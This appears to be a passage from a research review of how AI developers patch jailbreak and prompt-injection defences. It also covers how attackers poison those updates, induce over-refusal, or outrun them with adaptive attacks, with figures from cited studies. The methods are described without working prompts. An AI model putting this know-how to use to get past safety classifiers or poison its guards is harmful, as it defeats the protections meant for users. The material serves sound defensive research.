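SESG dealt with 14 of 15 threats between April and June 2026. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate its examples were also weak in that language. Sangfor's staff then took over. SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it could not learn the strategy of gradually leading a conversation towards a forbidden subject. Ming and colleagues work with or for the company whose product they tested, and their scores on collected prompts don't show how soon attackers got around each new version.

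*GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates its guard without human involvement. Every week or month, it searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds them to collections that the guard consults. It uses a dataset's popularity as a rough sign of quality. A private jailbreak would not appear in either source, and a newly published dataset might take time to become popular.

Automatic updates can also let an attacker influence training. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) planted harmful examples in the data that Rapid Response generates. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly to make such attacks harder.

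### How AI companies patch their systems

Anthropic uses proliferation, which generates variants of known jailbreaks, to repair the classifiers that guard its models against requests for help with weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company says it aims to strengthen these classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, depending on how serious it is. It cites work by Peng and colleagues as an important reason to think this is feasible.

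Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) includes a test on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while trying to break an earlier system. The company split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half, and trained a classifier on the result. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This test is harder than RapidResponseBench in one respect, because the later prompts came from people trying to get past the classifier and were not designed as variants of the earlier ones. But those people were attacking the old classifier, so the test doesn't show how they would have responded to the new one. The first half also contained about 8,000 prompts, far more than a few examples.

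Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deployment could take days. For repairs that only adjust the classifiers, Anthropic often expects a total of 1 to 10 days, so training is a small part of the response even when that total is one day. Attacks that expose a fundamental weakness may need weeks or months of work.

The update also blocked more harmless questions. On one set of advanced biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The filtered WildChat conversations would probably not have revealed this increase. Anthropic expects that training on more harmless biology questions would reduce it.

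OpenAI has described a similar process for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other content that an AI agent reads. The agent may follow these instead of the user's instructions. Blocking the whole task would often be a poor response because the user still wants the email answered or the page summarized. The developer has to teach the agent to ignore the hidden instructions and complete the task.

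*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a language model to attack the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The attacking model proposes hidden instructions, receives the agent's reasoning and actions from a simulator, and uses them to revise the instructions and try again. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently succeed. One search found a new class of attacks, and OpenAI sent a retrained agent to all Atlas users.

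This process searches for new attacks as the agent changes, which Peng and colleagues did not do in their tests. It can also find an attack before anyone uses it. But OpenAI published neither a response time nor success rates before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how well it worked. The company says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

Gavish (2026) similarly writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem a company solves and moves on from. According to a summary on daily.dev, Google's security team uses newly discovered attacks to generate synthetic training data, then retrains its classifiers on that data. Google DeepMind (2025) also warned that training a model to resist these attacks does not make it completely immune, and said its goal was to make attacks harder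 and more expensive.

Outside testers supply some of the examples. Anthropic reports that British and American government teams built a system that repeatedly refined a less effective jailbreak until it worked across many requests. Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards. Defenders who test only variants written in advance would miss such attacks.

### When a few failures are acceptable

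Rapid response needs at least one example of the new jailbreak. Unless a tester finds it first, a real attack must succeed before the defender can learn from it, however fast the update is.

Peng and colleagues therefore say that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could directly cause substantial damage. Rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs a jailbroken model for a long time. They add that attackers may first try a jailbreak on minor requests, such as getting the model to swear, which could warn the defender before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

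Anthropic's case for its safeguards similarly depends on attackers being unable to ask all their questions at once, for example because later questions depend on how earlier steps went. The company assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological, chemical or similar weapon. It expects a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that would still give an attacker 6 to 12 days of access, enough time to ask dozens of questions.

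Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, though it believes its safeguards reduce the risk from them too.

A public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers gives some support to the idea that misuse takes time. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four got past them on all eight. Those four took an average of about 50 hours each. Even after the first seven questions, the last took at least three more hours. But Anthropic cautions that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to break, because they were smaller and set to raise fewer false alarms.

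Governments, as well as developers, may decide which failures are acceptable. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model over a jailbreak, according to The Decoder. The order barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that the suspension lasted 19 days. That period included negotiations with the government, so it doesn't measure how long the repair took.

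Anthropic trained a new filter to block the requests involved, but it also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. When users complained about a different restriction on the same model, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that false positives might increase as the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats. As part of the agreement to restore Fable 5, Anthropic promised to share jailbreak information quickly and to set up a programme for outside researchers to report weaknesses, according to the Miami Herald.

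## How attackers exploit or outrun the updates

An attacker can poison a defender's update by planting examples in the training data that make the update harmful. An adaptive attacker instead waits until the update is deployed, then designs a new attack against it. Careful checks on the training examples can reduce poisoning, but they don't prevent a new attack on a model that learned only from genuine examples.

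### One planted example among ten

Like a wrong label, one planted image makes up 10% of a set of ten but only 0.002% of a set of 50,000. For example, if nine of ten values are 0, an attacker can move their average to 1 by supplying a tenth value of 10. To do the same with 50,000 values, the attacker would have to supply a value of 50,000, which a simple range check would reject.

Mixing the new examples into the original training data doesn't solve the problem, because any weighting that lets ten examples change the model also gives each of them a large influence. If ten new images join 50,000 old ones with equal weight, the planted image has almost no effect, and neither do the nine genuine attacks. If the defender gives the new images half the total weight, the planted one gets 5% of the total.

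Huang and colleagues attacked the proliferation step of Rapid Response. This step multiplies the damage because it can turn one planted jailbreak into 1,000 training prompts.

A planted example can even have the correct label, in which case checking the labels again would not reveal it. Suppose the intruder at the office door wears the cap that the company gives its staff. The engineers label his pictures "unknown", but the update may teach the system to reject anyone in that cap.

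### Poisoning through unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation is especially easy to poison because the model learns from incoming inputs that nobody has checked. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that a few malicious inputs can change the model's answers on other people's unaltered images.

The main weakness is in batch normalization, which subtracts a mean μ from each internal feature and divides by a standard deviation σ, much as CeTaD's normalization layers do. A deployed model normally keeps μ and σ fixed after training, but many adaptation methods recompute them from each new batch. Suppose 190 images in a batch of 200 have feature values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker submits the other ten, each with a value of 20. The batch mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. An unaltered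 image with a value of 2 is now normalized to about 0.22 instead of 2.

Wu, Jia and colleagues tested six adaptation methods with batches of 200 images. In each trial, the attacker tried to make the model give one chosen image a chosen wrong label. On ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with noise, blur and similar corruptions, the attack succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials with every method when ten images in the batch (5%) were malicious. On CIFAR-10-C, the equivalent for CIFAR-10, it succeeded in only about a quarter of trials with ten malicious images, and in 83% to 93% with forty (20%).

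The attacker could also try to damage the whole service. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on everyone else's images from 43–48% to 70–79%, depending on the method.

These attackers knew the model's current weights and could see the other images in the batch. Wu, Jia and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example of someone with this access, but acknowledge that it may be hard to get. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, removed one advantage by assuming that the attacker can't choose where the poisoned inputs appear in the stream. A low proportion of poisoned inputs still degraded the models significantly.

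*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier work may have overstated the risk. The attacker in this paper knows the model's architecture and original weights but not its current ones, sees only the answers to its own inputs, and must share the stream with other users. Su, Li and colleagues modified the attack by Wu, Jia and colleagues to fit these limits and tested it on seven adaptation methods. The average error on other users' CIFAR-10-C images rose only from 18.3% to 20.1%.

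But Su and colleagues then designed two attacks for the same limits, which raised the average error to about 36%. One attack raised the error of TENT, an adaptation method that simply minimizes entropy, from 19.7% to 73.9%, but raised the error of CoTTA, which changes more slowly, only from 16.5% to 17.5%. The error without any adaptation was 43.8%, so under this attack TENT did much worse than a model that never adapted, while CoTTA still did much better.

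The two groups also measured different things. Su and colleagues reported error rates across all the other users' images, which don't measure how often an attacker with limited knowledge could change the label of one chosen image, the most successful attack in the 2023 experiments.

Frequent updates can make poisoning worse. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies participants who each adapt a model to their own inputs and regularly merge the results. Merging more often strengthened the poisoning, whether the attacker had full access or limited knowledge. The paper calls full access unrealistic and treats it as an upper bound.

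### Making a filter block ordinary users

An attacker may want a filter to block harmless requests, which would make the service useless to the people who depend on it. In the earlier cap example, the outsider could cause this without getting through the door.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, fine-tuned ChatGPT models on harmless requests paired with refusals. They report that 20 such examples made a model refuse 78% of user prompts. That figure may apply only to prompts containing a trigger phrase, because they describe using 10 examples for the plain attack and 20 for a version that makes the model refuse only when the phrase is present.

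These attackers controlled the fine-tuning data, whereas someone who plants one example among ten has much less influence. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to refuse too much from very few examples, about as many as a defender would use in an emergency update.

An attacker can also exploit false alarms without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues found harmless-looking strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of the requests containing them. The attacker would first need a way to insert the strings into other people's requests. A defender who counts only missed attacks would not notice either problem.

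### Countermeasures and what they cost

**Vetting the examples.** A person can check where each example came from, whether it is really an attack, and whether several came from the same account. At Sangfor, people take two hours to confirm and describe a new threat. At the earlier rate of 80 successful attacks an hour, another 160 would succeed in that time, and a reviewer could still approve the pictures of the man in the cap.

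Automatic vetting is faster. Su and colleagues tested a filter that excludes inputs the model is uncertain about from each update, and three other safeguards. One requires the model to give similar answers on altered copies of an image. Another uses a slowly changing average of the model's weights to guide each update. The last resets a random 1% of the weights to their original values at each step. The table shows the error on other users' CIFAR-10-C images under two attacks. One attack uses inputs that the model confidently misclassifies, and the other uses inputs that leave it uncertain.

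| Safeguards added to entropy minimization | Confident errors | Uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Random resets | 29.7% | 50.7% |
| Filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Filter and altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Filter, altered copies and slow average | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |

The filter helps much more against uncertain inputs than against confident errors. With the filter, altered copies and slow average together, the error is close to the 19.7% of plain entropy minimization without an attack. Su and colleagues designed the confident attack partly to get past such filters, but neither attack targets the altered copies or the average. An attack designed against all three might do more damage.

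A filter that removes unusual inputs could also remove the genuine examples a defender needs to update the model against a new attack, because those examples may look unusual too.

**Limiting the influence of each example.** During training, each example i has a gradient g_i, which determines how it would change the weights. The defender can shorten any gradient longer than a limit c:

g_i · min(1, c/‖g_i‖)

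If each example's gradient is limited to size c, one planted example among ten contributes at most c/10 to the average gradient at each step. But a genuine new attack can also produce a large gradient, so the limit may slow the learning the defender wants. Replacing averages with medians has a similar drawback. If two of ten pictures show a lamp on the left and eight show it on the right, the median may ignore the left side.

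The slow average in the table also limits a planted example's immediate influence, because it keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step. If the updated weights then stay fixed, the average takes about 693 steps to move halfway towards them. A genuine repair would also take longer to appear in the average.

Wu, Jia and colleagues tested a limit on the batch statistics by mixing them with the fixed values from training:

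μ̄ = τ · μ_training + (1 − τ) · μ_batch

They mixed the variances in the same way. With τ at 0.6 and an adversarially trained model, 20 malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded in about 20% of trials on ImageNet-C. Accuracy on the corrupted images began to fall only at higher values of τ. Adversarial training alone also helped, but 32 malicious images still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Wu, Jia and colleagues caution that more malicious inputs may also overcome the combined defence.

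Before releasing an update, the defender can test it on held-out clean data, meaning ordinary inputs that the attacker could not have supplied. This should catch a guard that refuses 78% of prompts, but narrower damage is harder to find. If an update wrongly blocks one harmless prompt in a thousand, a test of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of including none of the blocked ones. Finding at least one with 95% probability takes about 3,000 prompts.

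Overall accuracy can also fail to reveal an attack on a single target. In one experiment on CIFAR-10-C, Wu, Jia and colleagues designed the poisoning to target one image without affecting the others. Accuracy on the other images fell by only about 2%, while the attack on the chosen image still succeeded more than 75% of the time.

**Rolling back.** If an update turns out to be harmful, the defender can restore the previous version. This is quick if the old weights were saved, but it brings back the weakness that the update repaired. The defender may also lose any later updates that built on the poisoned one. CeTaD and CAD make rolling back easier because they leave the original classifier unchanged. SESG retrains its guard from stored examples, so its operators could delete the planted examples and retrain the guard in about six hours.

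The random resets in the table are the tested safeguard most like a rollback. They gradually return weights to their original values, which erases poisoning along with useful changes. After 69 steps, about half the weights have been reset at least once. The resets reduced the damage when used alone but didn't help once the other three safeguards were in place.

Researchers have therefore measured filters, limits on influence and partial resets under attack, though mainly for test-time adaptation. The experiments above don't measure how well a release test on held-out data or a full rollback works under poisoning. It is also uncertain how much these defences would help with a labelled update from ten examples.

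### Attacking the updated model

Even if every example is genuine, the defender still has to find out how the update withstands an attack designed against it. Let M₀ be the old model, M₁ the updated one, and A(M, x) the result of attacking model M on input x. Two tests are possible:

- Old attacks: the share of inputs for which M₁ is correct on A(M₀, x).
- Recomputed attacks: the share for which M₁ is correct on A(M₁, x).

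An update can be tested against attacks that already exist or against an adaptive attacker, who has full knowledge of the defence and enough time to look for its weaknesses. Many of the results in earlier sections come from the first kind of test, including those for CAD, where the attackers don't know about the defence, and Rapid Response, where the variants were written in advance.

A test can also overstate a defence's robustness if the attack leaves many images unaltered. One of the nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues examined adds a layer based on a differential equation. Its developers had tested it with attacks computed on the underlying classifier. But the attack software returned the original image whenever it failed, and the classifier was already fairly robust, so most of the test images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy this way. In their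 final results, which used an attack that altered all the images, accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below that of the classifier alone.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen image and audio defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but the team bypassed every defence, substantially reducing its accuracy, and found that most added no robustness.

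The attacks required no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Developers had often tested their defence with an attack designed for a different one. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the input caused large jumps inside the network. This hid the gradient that an attack would normally follow, but the damaging inputs still existed.

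No single attack worked against all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated. This is a serious problem for rapid updates, because a defender who releases a new version every day would need someone to look for its weaknesses every day. They also found that adding a defence to adversarial training often made the model less robust, because the attack used in training was too weak. A defender can make the same mistake during an update.

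### Language-model defences since 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did a similar study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work, choosing from automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient-based attacks and human testers. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

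| Type of defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Above 95% for all three tested |
| Training on known attacks | 96% and 100% for two, and every case tested for the third |
| Separate filters | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know | 76% for one, rising to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

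The other hidden-check defence used a different measure, and the attack got past it in every case. The researchers tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the rates don't show which defence is best. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic judges can also be fooled.

In a public competition with more than 500 participants, people found successful attacks in every scenario tested. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human testers together in 100%. An individual tester could not necessarily break every defence, but one success can be enough if the attacker shares the method.

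Training on a fixed set of attacks offered little protection. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it recomputes attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack used. Proliferation also produces a fixed set of prompts, however large, so there is reason to expect adaptive attackers to get around a guard trained on them.

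The study doesn't settle whether repeated updates can keep up. Each defence stayed the same while the attacker kept trying, whereas a real defender might notice the attempts and respond. The automated attack on the filters also received their confidence scores, which a public service could hide. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computing because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how long it would take, which matters a great deal to a defender who updates every few hours.

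Smaller studies from 2026 support the main finding. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. On one model, the highest success rates averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 points. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the exact rates may not apply more widely. The paper also found that adversarial training was brittle when the generated examples covered too few strategies.

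*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A program can detect a known secret much more easily than harmful advice, so this result may not apply to other jailbreaks.

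### CeTaD's two rounds

Wu and colleagues, who developed CeTaD, ran a small test of repeated attacks and updates. In each round, the attacker had access to the whole system, including the current defence, and the defender then trained on ten attacked and ten clean images.

| Round | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.83% | 55.47% |
| 2 | 78.71% | 64.84% |

Both scores improved, which is encouraging for an update from 20 images. But the 9.37-point gain may be partly due to chance. In another test with the same kind of training data, CeTaD's robust accuracy after one update was 48.24%, about 7 points lower than after the first round here.

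The attack also comes before the update in each round, so the 64.84% seems to measure how well the second update handled attacks on the first version. It doesn't appear to include a new attack on the final system. The main text doesn't report how long each round took or any retest of the first round's attacks.

Two rounds provide only one change in scores, which isn't enough to show that the scores would settle down as updates continue. If each later gain were half the previous one, robust accuracy would approach 74.2%. It could equally fall back to 55% in the third round and keep alternating. Wu and colleagues call the test a pilot and say only that it shows potential.

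Testing more rounds wouldn't be enough if the test covered only the latest attack. Suppose an attacker has three methods and the model can resist only two at a time. Each update stops the current method but makes the model vulnerable to one it stopped before. Accuracy on the latest attack could be 65% after every update, which would look stable, even though the attacker always had another method that worked.

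### Testing a series of updates

A sound test has to include the whole cycle of attack and repair, repeated over many rounds:

1. The attacker searches for a way past the current system, with full knowledge of how it works, and starts using the attack.
2. The defender receives only what a real service would collect, such as the first ten cases somebody notices. In some runs, one of them is a planted example.
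3. The clock runs from the first successful attack until the update is in service. It includes noticing, labelling, training and release checks.
4. The attacker recomputes the attack against the updated system and may also switch to a different method.
5. The testers rerun every earlier attack and measure accuracy or false alarms on new ordinary inputs.

The testers should repeat the series with different starting examples, since one set of ten can differ a lot from another. They should also check that the recomputed attack does at least as much damage as the old ones. If it doesn't, the search was probably too weak. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) follows part of this procedure by training a new attacker from scratch for each combination of model and defence.

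The time measurements can show whether updates keep up even if no version is secure for long. Let D be the hours the defender needs to stop an attack, and A the hours the attacker then needs to find another. If each update stops the current attack completely, the attacker has a working method for this share of the time:

D / (A + D)

If D is 2 hours and A is 6 hours, the share is 25%. At 80 an hour, that comes to 14,400 successful attacks in 30 days. If the defender takes 16 hours, as SESG does even without counting the time to notice an attack, the share rises to 73% and the total to about 41,900.

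Only the ratio of A to D affects the share, so making new attacks take twice as long to find helps as much as halving the response time. A defence that an adaptive attacker can eventually break may therefore still be useful. But an attacker who collects several methods before using the first can switch as soon as an update arrives. A is then close to zero until the collection runs out, and even a two-hour update leaves the attacker with a working method nearly all the time.
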